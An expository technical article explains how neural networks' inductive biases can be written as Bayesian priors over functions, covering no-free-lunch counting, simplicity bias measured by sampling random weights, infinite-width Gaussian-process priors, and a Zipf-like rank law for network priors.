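# Writing the inductive biases of neural networks as an explicit Bayesian prior

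## Inductive bias, priors and the choices that define one

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the program's outputs match a collection of examples. The examples never cover every input the network will meet, but the trained network still gives an output for the rest, and many different choices of those outputs fit the examples equally well. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it arrive at one of these choices rather than another. The term predates modern networks. Gordon and desJardins begin their survey of work on selecting biases with Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples.

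An inductive bias can be written as a Bayesian prior, which assigns a probability to each thing the network might learn before it sees any data. If the prior is accurate, we can use probability theory to combine it with the training examples and calculate what the network will probably do on untested inputs. Statisticians have long used priors to express their own beliefs. Using one to describe a trained machine is newer and involves some choices that the textbook definition leaves open.

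### Why examples do not settle the answer

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a version of the "no free lunch" theorem that requires only counting. There are $k^n$ functions from $n$ possible inputs to $k$ possible outputs. After $m$ observations, $k^{n-m}$ of them still fit, because each unobserved input can go to any of the $k$ outputs. For any unobserved input, exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of the remaining functions give each possible output, so the functions that fit the data are split evenly among the possible outputs.

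Their worked example has 19 inputs and 19 outputs, both numbered 0 to 18. The learner observes that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. About 288 quintillion functions ($19^{16}$) fit these observations, and $19^{15}$ of them send 0 to any given output. A learner that starts with equal probability on every function therefore gives each output for 0 a probability of 1/19, the same as before it saw the data.

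Most people would guess 0, from the rule $f_1(x) = x$. But the rule

$$f_2(x) = x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9 \pmod{19}$$

The cubic $f_2$, computed mod 19 (keeping the remainder after division by 19), also fits all three observations, and it sends 0 to 9. Statistical learning theory gives guarantees for small families, but these don't favour $f_1$ over $f_2$. The rule $f_1$ belongs to the family of 361 straight lines, and $f_2$, although it is one of 130,321 cubics, also belongs to a family of 361, the cubics that begin $x^3 - 4x^2$. That family looks contrived, and Ebtekar and colleagues did build it from $f_2$, but the two cases are formally symmetric. If the truth is $f_1$, the lines do well and these 361 cubics do badly, and if the truth is $f_2$, the reverse holds. The guarantee limits the gap between performance on training data and on new data, but it doesn't help find a small family that contains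 a good rule.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience with earlier problems does not supply the missing preference, because the same count applies to complete functions. After a learner has seen any number of them, every candidate for the next one remains equally well supported. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution in which each creature computes one fixed function and survives a day only if it gives the right output for that day's input. After three days of selection on 4, 8 and 11, the survivors all fit the data, but if the initial population was an even sample of all functions, they do no better than chance on day four.

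The theorem is less discouraging in practice than it sounds, because an even distribution over problems consists almost entirely of noise, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They measure this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs a given object. No algorithm can compute that length in general, but any successful compression gives an upper bound on it. Among bit strings of a given length, at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. Real datasets are far more compressible. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of several tabular and image datasets, and the savings on the image datasets alone were enough to reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels were random.

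This seems right as an answer to pessimism about machine learning, but it identifies a bias that suits the problems people actually have rather than removing the need for one. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes the usual Bayesian position similarly: a prior expresses inductive assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others, and nobody can justify them in an absolute sense.

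### Bayes' rule on four functions

Bayes' rule is the recipe for combining a prior with data. For a function $f$ and a training set $S$,

$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}.$$

Here $P(f)$ is the prior over functions. The likelihood $P(S \mid f)$ is the probability of the observed examples if $f$ is the true rule. The posterior $P_B(f \mid S)$ is the probability of $f$ given those examples. The denominator $P(S)$, which statisticians call the evidence or marginal likelihood, is the sum of prior times likelihood over all functions. Dividing by it makes the posterior sum to one.

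There are four functions from one bit to one bit, few enough to work through by hand. Suppose the learner has the prior in the table below and sees one example, in which input 0 gives output 0. We use a 0-1 likelihood, which is 1 for any function that fits every example and 0 for any other.

| Function | Output on 0 | Output on 1 | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 2/3 |
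| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the input | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Flip the input | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The evidence is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and dividing by it gives the last column. The prediction for the unseen input 1 is therefore output 0, with probability 2/3. An even prior would have given 1/2.

"Always 0" was twice as probable as "copy the input" before the example, and it still is afterwards. A 0-1 likelihood eliminates functions that don't fit the data and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged, so every preference among the functions that fit comes from the prior. This is very nearly Mitchell's definition of bias in numerical form, and it makes this crude likelihood convenient for studying networks that fit their training data perfectly.

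### From weights to functions

The four-function prior above was made up, but a network's weights can generate a prior. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant describe the standard network design in *Bayesian models and neural networks*. Simple units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by the weights on the connections, adds up the results and passes the total through a non-linear function. Training starts from random weights and uses a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from their targets. Gradient descent calculates how the loss changes with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this with one example or a small batch at a time.

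The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with those weights. *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) uses this map to define a prior $P(f)$, the probability that randomly chosen weights give the function $f$. Many weight settings give the same function, so $P(f)$ measures the share of weight space, by volume, that gives $f$.

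The shares can be very unequal even when the weights are spread perfectly evenly. Take about the smallest network possible, a single unit with two binary inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, which outputs 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is above zero and 0 otherwise. Choose the pair $(w_1, w_2)$ at random from a square centred on zero, with every point equally likely. The input (0,0) always gives 0. The other three depend on where the weights fall:

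| Weights | Output on (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Function | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 1, 1, 1 | $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 1/4 |
| Both negative | 0, 0, 0 | Always 0 | 1/4 |
| $w_1$ positive, $w_2$ negative and smaller in size | 0, 1, 1 | Copy $x_1$ | 1/8 |
| $w_1$ positive, $w_2$ negative and larger in size | 0, 1, 0 | $x_1$ and not $x_2$ | 1/8 |
| $w_2$ positive, $w_1$ negative and smaller in size | 1, 0, 1 | Copy $x_2$ | 1/8 |
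| $w_2$ positive, $w_1$ negative and larger in size | 1, 0, 0 | $x_2$ and not $x_1$ | 1/8 |

Of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, two each occupy a quarter of the square, four each occupy an eighth, and the other ten, including "$x_1$ and $x_2$", occupy none of it. A flat prior over weights is therefore an uneven prior over functions, and one that generalises. Conditioning it on the single example that (1,1) gives 1 leaves three functions, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Together they predict output 1 for the unseen input (1,0) with probability 3/4. A flat prior over the 16 functions, conditioned on the same example, would give a probability of 1/2.

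Mingard and colleagues prove a general version for a single unit with $n$ inputs, under any weight distribution that stays the same when a weight changes sign. The number of inputs that the unit maps to 1 is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to $2^n - 1$. In the proof, they pick the sizes of the weights first and then the signs. Once the sizes are fixed, each of the $2^n$ equally likely sign patterns gives a different number of ones. Only the function "always 0" maps no input to 1, so it has probability $2^{-n}$. With seven inputs that is 1/128, whereas a flat prior over all Boolean functions of seven inputs would give it $2^{-128}$. Larger networks are too complicated for such a clean argument, so researchers have to measure their bias towards simple functions by sampling.

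### What the prior ranges over

Anyone who writes a prior for a network has to decide what to assign probabilities to. A prior over weights can be sampled in one line of code, but it is hard to interpret. Neal (1994), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, argued that such a prior has no direct meaning and that what matters is the prior over functions it implies. The common default, which gives every weight an independent standard normal distribution, can mislead. Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, warns that in high dimensions it puts nearly all the probability on a thin spherical shell, which in most cases doesn't reflect any knowledge about the problem.

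Putting the prior directly on functions avoids this, but requires a manageable way to describe a distribution over functions. The usual tool is the Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function gives the expected value at each input, and a kernel gives how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. If the kernel is large for nearby inputs, the functions are smooth. With Gaussian noise on the observations, the posterior has an exact formula.

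Neal connected the two options. In a network with one hidden layer and suitable independent random weights, the output is a sum of independent contributions, one per hidden unit, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as the layer grows. In the infinite-width limit, the weight prior becomes a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the activation function and the weight variances. Fortuin lists later extensions to deep, convolutional and attention networks. All of these results concern a limit that real networks, which have finite width, do not reach.

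A prior can also range over computer programs, as in Solomonoff induction, which gives shorter programs higher probability. As with weights, many different programs compute the same function. A prior can range over whole tasks too. Griffiths and colleagues describe a form of meta-learning in which training adjusts a network's starting weights until a few steps of gradient descent are enough for any task in a family. Under certain conditions, the learned starting weights act as the mean of a Gaussian prior over the weights for a new task. Such a prior describes what the learner has picked up from earlier tasks as well as how its makers built it.

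### Which likelihood goes with it

The same prior gives different predictions under different likelihoods. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, those of the four one-bit functions above that contradict the example keep a little probability, and the probability of "always 0" drops from 0.67 to 0.62.

For numerical outputs the usual assumption is Gaussian noise with some variance $\sigma_t^2$ around the network's output. Combine it with a Gaussian prior of variance $\sigma_w^2$ on each weight. Griffiths and colleagues show that the single most probable setting of the weights is then the one that minimises

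$$\sum_i (t_i - y_i)^2 + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_w^2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^2,$$

where $t_i$ are the targets and $y_i$ the outputs. The first sum is the ordinary squared-error loss. The second is a penalty on large weights, and under gradient descent it shrinks every weight slightly at each step, a trick that engineers had already found independently and named weight decay.

Only the ratio of the two variances appears. Double both and the best weights stay where they were. So somebody who inspects only the final weights cannot tell a tight prior with clean data from a proportionally looser prior with noisier data, and a claim about a network's prior means little until its author also states the likelihood. (The spread of the full posterior does depend on the separate values, but ordinary training returns one set of weights and not a spread.)

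### Which learner it describes

"The network" can mean the architecture alone (the number of layers and how they connect) or the architecture together with the optimiser and all its settings. Mingard and colleagues count both the architecture and the optimiser among the sources of inductive bias, along with weight decay, early stopping and dropout (leaving out random parts of the network during training).

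Mingard and colleagues' $P(f)$ depends on the architecture and the distribution of random weights, and involves no training. Describing the whole training recipe requires a different distribution, the trained-network distribution $P_{SGD}(f \mid S)$, which is the probability that training on $S$ from random starting weights ends at the function $f$. They expect the untrained prior to be informative about trained networks so long as SGD behaves enough like Bayesian inference with that prior. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer could vary between settings.

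Early stopping shows how a training setting can affect the prior. Griffiths and colleagues report that in special cases, stopping gradient descent after $t$ steps gives the same result as training to the end with a penalty on the weights whose strength is proportional to $1/t$. In Bayesian terms, this penalty is a Gaussian prior whose variance grows with training time. Two copies of one architecture, trained on the same data for different lengths of time, would then have different priors. If a prior describes only the architecture, researchers can work it out once and reuse it with any dataset. A prior that also covers the training settings should match trained networks more closely, but researchers may need to redo it whenever the learning rate changes.

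### Belief and description

Bayesian neural networks began as a way to build better learners. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, used the evidence to compare models. He argued that the evidence automatically penalises models that are too flexible, and found that it correlated well with generalisation when the model suited the problem. Neal (1994), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, explained that beliefs from background knowledge should ideally determine the prior, but that a prior over network weights has no obvious relation to anything people know. He addressed this problem by taking infinite-width limits, which let a modeller see what sort of functions a weight prior implied. *Computing with Infinite Networks* extended this approach by integrating out the weights analytically, which left far fewer quantities to sample.

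So far the prior has been somebody's belief, or at least a stand-in for one. Fortuin gives the orthodox rule that a prior should reflect what the modeller believes before seeing any data. When Mingard and colleagues calculate $P(f)$ for a network with random weights, they use the same mathematics to describe the network rather than anyone's belief. The two-input unit above gives "$x_1$ and $x_2$" a probability of zero, which is correct as a description of the unit because no choice of weights computes that function. It would be an absurd belief about the world, since many things depend on two conditions holding together.

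A prior that states a learner's beliefs can match the problem poorly, and the learner then generalises badly. A prior that describes a network is wrong when it fails to predict what the network does, including its errors, so it can be accurate even for a network that generalises very badly.

Griffiths and colleagues call this second use Bayesian inference as a model of neural networks, and they compare it with the way psychologists build Bayesian models of human learners. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a language model in this way. The researchers give the model example points from functions sampled from known Gaussian processes, and the model predicts the value at a new point. They then calculate how probable that prediction is under a Gaussian process given the same examples, repeating the calculation for several kernels. The kernel that scores best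 summarises the model's inductive bias, even if nobody believes in that kernel and the language model contains nothing resembling one. The method can only rank the kernels that the researchers chose to try, so the best of them may still describe the model poorly.

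## Measuring the prior of an untrained network

With only two weights, we could read each function's share of weight space off a square. For larger networks, researchers estimate the shares by drawing random weights many times and counting which functions come out. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, define the quantity they want to estimate as

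$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{N}(\theta) = f]\,P_{par}(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

$\theta$ stands for all the weights, $P_{par}$ for the distribution they are drawn from, and $\mathcal{N}(\theta)$ for the function the network computes with them. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if that function is $f$ and 0 otherwise, so the integral is the probability that weights drawn from $P_{par}$ give $f$.

### Drawing weights and counting

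The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a distribution for the weights, usually the one from which training would start.
2. Fix a list of inputs.
3. Draw a set of weights, run the network on every input in the list, and turn each output into a label (1 if it is above zero, 0 otherwise). The labels, written in order, form a string of bits, and this string counts as the function.
4. Repeat the third step many times and divide the number of appearances of each string by the number of draws.

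The list has to be finite because a network with continuous weights gives slightly different outputs on every draw of the weights. If we compared the raw outputs on all possible inputs, practically no function would appear twice, so we would have almost no repeats to count.

The choice of inputs also affects the result. Suppose we record the output of the two-input unit from the previous section only on (0,1) and (1,0). These two outputs depend only on the signs of $w_2$ and $w_1$, respectively, so all four patterns have probability 1/4 and the measured prior is uniform. The unevenness appears only when we also record the output on (1,1). The procedure measures a prior over labellings of particular inputs, so a poor choice of inputs can hide a bias completely.

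Most of the experiments use Boolean functions of seven bits, because the list of inputs can then include all 128 possibilities. Each function is a string of 128 bits, so there are $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. The experiments usually take $10^8$ draws. A function with probability one in a million then appears about 100 times, which is enough to estimate its probability to within roughly 10%. A function with probability one in a billion will most likely never appear. If it appears once, its measured frequency is ten times too high, so Mingard and colleagues discarded all functions that appeared only once in their 2019 experiments. The average probability of a seven-bit function is about $3 \times 10^{-39}$, so counting can measure only the most probable functions, and claims about the others rest on theory or extrapolation.

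### Simple functions come up far more often

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) ran this experiment with ReLU networks, whose units pass on a positive total unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Mingard and colleagues report that the prior was insensitive to the choice of weight distribution and fell exponentially with the complexity of the function.

Since nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, these researchers use a stand-in based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods behind common file-compression formats. A Lempel-Ziv compressor reads a string from left to right and saves space whenever it meets a stretch that has occurred before. A string such as 010101... therefore gets a low score and a random-looking string gets a high one. With $\tilde K(f)$ for the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the function's 128-bit string, the pattern they found is

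$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. This is an upper limit. Complex functions always have low probability, but a simple function may have low probability too.

Mingard and colleagues (2019) found the same kind of limit in much smaller models. They drew $10^8$ sets of weights for a single unit with seven inputs, once from a Gaussian and once from a uniform distribution, and $10^8$ more for a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. In all three cases, the probabilities ranged over many orders of magnitude, and the upper limit on a function's probability fell as its Lempel-Ziv complexity rose.

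The bias was stronger with the hidden layer. The slope $a$ is roughly $\log_2$ of the number of functions the network can compute, divided by the complexity of the most complex one. A hidden layer greatly increases the number of functions but may not change the maximum complexity much, so it makes the slope steeper and the bias stronger.

Some of this bias is only a preference for functions that give nearly all inputs the same label. As the previous section described, a single unit is equally likely to map any number of inputs to 1. Only one function has no ones, and a seven-input unit can compute just seven functions with exactly one, so each of these gets a large share of the probability. The share for functions with about 64 ones is divided among many more. But Mingard and colleagues also compared functions with the same number of ones, and often found a further preference for the simpler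 ones. The most probable functions with 64 ones were more probable than the most probable with 47, apparently because regular patterns like 0101 are possible with 64 ones. This second preference depends on the shape of the weight distribution, and was weaker for uniform weights than for Gaussian ones.

### The coding-theorem argument

The bound comes from algorithmic information theory, and the argument for it applies to many input-output maps besides neural networks. Suppose a short program can describe the architecture, the weight distribution and the list of inputs. Given unlimited time, the program could calculate the probability $P(f)$ of every function $f$. It could then give each function a code word, with shorter words for more probable functions. The word for $f$ needs only about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits, by a standard result in coding theory.

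The description of the experiment followed by the code word for $f$ is therefore a program that outputs $f$. The shortest such program can't be longer than this one, so

$$K(f) \leq \log_2\frac{1}{P(f)} + K(M) + c,$$

where $K(M)$ is the length of the description of the map from weights to functions and $c$ is a constant. Rearranging gives $P(f) \leq 2^{-K(f)+K(M)+c}$. A function with probability 1/1000, for instance, has a code word of about ten bits, so its complexity is at most ten bits more than the cost of describing the network.

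The argument is elegant, but it proves less about the experiments than the plots might suggest. Mingard and colleagues point out that the rigorous result holds only for true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large. No 128-bit string has a complexity much above 128 bits, and a program describing a network could easily use that many by itself. If it did, the theorem would not constrain seven-bit functions. Why the bound works so well with Lempel-Ziv complexity in such a small system is not fully understood.

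The argument also doesn't show that networks are biased. A flat prior, which gives every function probability $2^{-128}$, satisfies the bound. The theorem implies only that a strong bias, if there is one, must be towards simplicity. The bound depends on the network only through $K(M)$, so it may miss differences between architectures that matter in practice.

Direct proofs of bias exist for a few special cases. Besides their theorem on single units, Mingard and colleagues prove that adding ReLU layers strengthens the preference for lopsided functions in the infinite-width limit. Mingard's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), studies a network with discrete weights whose settings correspond one to one with logical formulas of the form "(this and that) or (this and that)". This network's prior exponentially favours functions with short formulas.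 *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites a more general result by Buzaglo and colleagues, who show that if a narrow network can compute the target, a typical random wide network that fits the training data will generalise well, because the wide network has a great many redundant ways to compute what the narrow one does.

Researchers also disagree about what the Lempel-Ziv result means. Mingard and colleagues (2025) suggest exploring links to Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor based on true Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg finds the empirical result interesting but doubts that it helps to treat this prior as a proxy for "the" universal one, since any computable predictor favours simplicity under some measure. On this view, the result identifies one particular bias, and we still have to find out which kinds of data it suits. This seems right,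 and a separate section below discusses the choice of complexity measure.

### Weakening the bias

Showing that networks are biased towards simple functions and that they generalise well doesn't show that the first causes the second. One would like to vary the bias and see what happens. This is hard with ReLU networks, whose prior barely changes with the size of the weights. (Without constants added at each unit, doubling all the weights of a ReLU network makes its output larger but never changes its sign, so the labels stay the same.)

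Mingard and colleagues therefore used tanh networks. The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. It is nearly a straight line around zero and nearly flat further out, so the size of the weights affects what the network computes. When the standard deviation $\sigma_w$ of the weights is small, the network is in what physicists call the ordered regime, where similar inputs become more similar from layer to layer. When $\sigma_w$ is above a threshold, the network becomes chaotic. Small differences between inputs then grow with every layer, so a deep network gives nearly unrelated outputs to nearly identical inputs.

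The test network had ten layers of 40 units. At $\sigma_w = 1$ its prior resembled that of a ReLU network, and the simplicity bias weakened as $\sigma_w$ rose to 8. The researchers then trained networks from 1000 random starts on 64 of the 128 inputs until training error reached zero, and tested them on the other 64. The $\sigma_w = 8$ networks generalised much worse than the $\sigma_w = 1$ networks on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex ones. The $\sigma_w = 1$ networks most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the $\sigma_w = 8$ networks typically learned one more complex than the target.

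This is surprising because the prior at $\sigma_w = 8$ still strongly favours simplicity. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. But complex functions far outnumber simple ones. There are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$, so if each has a probability of around $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. This is nearly what they measured at $\sigma_w = 1$.

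Now suppose the bias is slightly weaker, and each function has a probability proportional to $2^{-0.9K}$. The total probability at complexity $K$ then grows as $2^{0.1K}$. Functions of complexity 120 are together about a thousand times as probable as functions of complexity 20, even though each of the simpler functions is far more probable than each of the complex ones. So a network needs a bias of about the right strength, and a bias that strongly favors individual simple functions over individual complex ones can still be too weak.

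A further experiment distinguishes this bias from the older idea that learners generalise because they cannot express complex functions. The researchers trained on 100 of the 128 inputs and discarded every solution above some maximum complexity. All the learners did best when the maximum equalled the complexity of the target. As the maximum rose further, error grew steadily for an unbiased learner, which picks evenly among the permitted functions that fit the training data. The error of the $\sigma_w = 1$ network hardly changed, because it rarely produced the complex functions even though it could express them.

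They found a similar pattern on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Generalisation got worse with larger $\sigma_w$ and more layers, both of which push a tanh network further into chaos. Here they measured complexity by estimating how densely the network's decision boundaries lie around the images, and larger weights again shifted the prior towards complex functions.

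These interventions don't fully isolate the effect of the prior, since $\sigma_w$ also determines where training starts and how well it proceeds. Training can also change the scale of the weights. Mingard gives the example of a network that starts in the chaotic regime and is then trained with strong weight decay. Its weights may shrink so far that the prior for a smaller $\sigma_w$ describes the final network better than the prior for its initial $\sigma_w$.

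### Predicting the complexity of what training finds

Better evidence comes from using the measured prior to make a quantitative prediction. Mingard and colleagues apply Bayes' rule with a 0-1 likelihood and average over training sets. If a function disagrees with the target on a fraction $\epsilon(f)$ of all inputs, its chance of fitting $m$ independently drawn examples is $(1-\epsilon(f))^m$. A function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs has about a one in 850 chance of fitting 64 examples. The average posterior is then roughly

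$$\langle P(f \mid S)\rangle_m \approx \frac{P(f)\,(1-\epsilon(f))^m}{\langle P(S)\rangle_m}.$$

Nobody can evaluate this for $10^{38}$ functions, so they group the functions by complexity. They estimate the prior for each level, $P(K)$, by counting the untrained networks that fall in it. For the likelihood, they average the chances of fitting the data over the five functions at that level with the fewest errors. They use only these five because functions with more errors are exponentially less likely to fit the data, so the best few dominate. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and normalizing gives a predicted distribution over the complexity of the learned function.

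They compared this prediction with trained networks for three targets (with Lempel-Ziv complexities of 31.5, 66.5 and 101.5), three training set sizes (32, 64 and 100) and both values of $\sigma_w$. The prediction captured the main trends throughout, including the difference between the two kinds of network. Using one or fifty functions per level instead of five changed little.

A measurement on untrained networks, combined with a calculation about the data that involves no network, predicts roughly how complex the learned function will be. This is impressive for such a crude approximation. But the likelihood requires knowing the target's labels on every input, including the test inputs, so the method can explain results on known problems but can't forecast performance on an unknown one. For the image datasets, the systems were too large to calculate a likelihood at all. The method also predicts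 only complexity, and two functions of equal complexity can make completely different mistakes. The next section takes up the harder question of whether the posterior $P_B(f \mid S)$ matches the trained-network distribution $P_{SGD}(f \mid S)$ function by function.

### The infinite-width prior

For very wide networks there is an alternative to drawing weights. Neal's argument, that a sum of many independent contributions becomes Gaussian, applies to a deep network one layer at a time. In the limit of infinite width, the totals arriving at any layer follow a Gaussian process, and the kernel of each layer determines the kernel of the next. Leaving out the constants that real networks add at each unit, the rule is

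$$k_{l+1}(x, x') = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(v)\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function (tanh, say), and $u$ and $v$ are Gaussian variables with mean zero whose variances and covariance come from $k_l$. To find the prior of a ten-layer network, one starts from the similarity between the raw inputs and applies the rule once per layer. Each step requires only a two-dimensional average, which a computer can do quickly and which has an exact formula for some activation functions, including ReLU.

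The kernel then gives the probability of any set of labels. For two inputs whose outputs have correlation $\rho$, a random network gives both the same label with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$. This is 1/2 for uncorrelated outputs and 2/3 for a correlation of 0.5. Long lists of inputs have no such simple formula, but one can sample directly from the Gaussian process and count how often each labelling occurs, or use approximations that also estimate the probabilities of labellings too rare to appear in the samples.

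The kernel also helps show how chaos affects the prior. As Mingard explains, in very deep networks the correlations between outputs all approach the same value $\rho$, whatever the inputs. In the chaotic regime, $\rho$ falls towards zero as $\sigma_w$ grows. The labels then become independent, with either value equally likely, so the prior over functions becomes flat.

For the seven-bit functions, Mingard and colleagues found that an exact Gaussian-process calculation, which describes the limit of infinite width, closely matched the results of training their network of width 40 with a squared-error loss. This is encouraging for using the limit to study why networks generalise at all. However, a fixed kernel leaves out feature learning, the change during training in the network's internal representations of its inputs. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* shows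 that the limit depends on how one scales the network and its prior as the width grows. Under only some scalings do the hidden layers barely change and learning reduce to using a fixed kernel.

### A rank law for priors

Complexity measures are somewhat arbitrary, and one can describe a prior without them. List the functions from most to least probable, so that the most probable has rank 1, and ask how quickly the probability falls. Mingard's thesis reports that for a wide range of networks it follows

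$$P(f) \propto \frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}(f)^{\alpha}}$$

with $\alpha$ close to 1. The case $\alpha = 1$ is Zipf's law, which is best known from the frequencies of words.

The thesis tests fully connected and convolutional networks, a residual network, a transformer, a graph network and a standard kernel method on various datasets. For each, it draws $10^8$ samples of how the model labels either 20 or 100 inputs. With 20 inputs there are about a million possible labellings, so the samples cover nearly the whole distribution. Zipf's law holds except for a few of the most probable labellings and the least probable ones, where probability drops faster. With 100 inputs there are about $10^{30}$ labellings, and the samples reach a tiny fraction of them. The rest can still be checked indirectly. If Zipf's law holds at every rank, the height of the curve is determined because all the probabilities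 must add up to one, and the predicted height fits the samples. An exponent of 1.1 would predict a height about seven times greater.

The rank law does not determine which functions come first. Different architectures put the functions in different orders, so two networks can have the same exponent and still generalise differently.

A simple case shows how the law can arise. Suppose the outputs on 20 inputs are Gaussian and every pair has correlation 0.5. We can write each output as the sum of a shared random number and a private one of equal variance. An output is positive when its private number exceeds the negative of the shared number, so the number of ones depends only on where the negated shared number falls among the 20 private ones. All 21 positions are equally likely. Each possible number of ones from 0 to 20 therefore has probability 1/21, split evenly among the labellings with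 that many ones:

| Number of ones | Probability of each labelling | Lowest rank in the group | Probability × rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 20 | 1 in 21 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 2 or 18 | 1 in 3,990 | 422 | 0.11 |
| 5 or 15 | 1 in 325,584 | 43,400 | 0.13 |
| 8 or 12 | 1 in 2,645,370 | 527,900 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1 in 3,879,876 | 1,048,576 | 0.27 |

Under an exact Zipf's law, the last column would be constant. Here it changes by less than a factor of three while the rank changes by a factor of half a million. Yet this prior is almost useless for learning, because all inputs are interchangeable under it and only the overall share of ones can be learned from data. Mingard makes the same point about such kernels, noting that a prior can be Zipfian and contain no information about the structure of the inputs.

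Statisticians call the shared random number in this example a latent variable. *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (Aitchison, Corradi and Latham, 2014) showed that when a few hidden causes affect many observations at once, Zipf's law follows under very mild conditions, even if the data for each fixed value of the hidden causes don't obey it. Mingard applies this result to kernels. If the kernel's eigenvalues (the strengths of the independent patterns that make up its random functions) fall off fast enough, a few strong patterns play the same role as the shared number. The derivation replaces the hard threshold on outputs with a smooth one and treats the weak patterns as random. The evidence for Zipf's law in networks of finite width is purely experimental.

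### Is an exponent of one necessary?

Mingard and his co-authors also argue that a prior needs an exponent near 1 to learn well. Their theorem for exponents below 1 concerns exact Bayesian inference on yes-or-no labels. There are $m$ possible inputs, the learner sees the labels of a fraction $q$ of them, and $m$ goes to infinity while $q$ stays fixed. The theorem assumes the ordering most helpful to the learner, which ranks functions by how closely they agree with the target.

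Consider the functions that fit all the training data but are wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the unseen inputs. Functions with a larger $\epsilon$ have a lower prior probability, but there are exponentially more of them. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the growth in numbers wins at first, and the posterior concentrates on functions with a positive error, given by

$$\log\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon} - 1\right) = \alpha \log\left(\frac{1}{(1-q)\,\epsilon} - 1\right).$$

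If the learner has seen half of the inputs, solving this gives a test error of at least 29% for $\alpha = 0.5$, about 5% for $\alpha = 0.8$ and 0.2% for $\alpha = 0.9$. So the theorem convincingly rules out flat priors, but an exponent slightly below 1 adds very little error in the best case. The error could be much larger with a realistic ordering. The result extends to priors that aren't exact power laws, if they are flatter than Zipf's law over a wide range of ranks.

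For exponents above 1, the problem is underfitting, and the theorem needs a softer likelihood, which assumes that each training label is wrong with probability $\epsilon_0 = 1/(1+e^{\kappa})$. A larger $\kappa$ means more trust in the labels. A learner whose prior suits the target should disagree with a fraction $\epsilon_0$ of the training labels. If the functions are in random order, the actual fraction is $1/(1+e^{\kappa/\alpha})$. With $\kappa = 2$, a prior with exponent 2 disagrees with 27% of the labels when it should disagree with 12%. Mingard shows that, for any ordering, the learner underfits exponentially many targets if $\kappa$ is large enough.

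The theorem about flat priors is more damaging than the one about steep priors. A prior that is too flat fails on every target, even with the best possible ordering of functions. One that is too steep also fails on many targets, but nearly all possible targets are noise that nobody needs to learn. A steep prior that ranked realistic functions near the top might still do very well, and the theorem about steep priors doesn't rule this out.

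The experiments mostly test priors flatter than Zipf's law, which have exponents below 1. In a ten-layer tanh network on MNIST images with two classes, a larger $\sigma_w$ lowered the exponent and raised the test error. The error stayed between the theoretical lower bound and an upper bound. The upper bound depends on the rank of the correct labelling, which is impossible to measure with 10,000 images, so Mingard estimated it by assuming that the bound was exact at $\sigma_w = 1$. The agreement with the upper bound is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. None of the untrained networks had an exponent above 1, although an effective prior, inferred from networks after training, can be steeper than Zipf's law when the learning rate is large.

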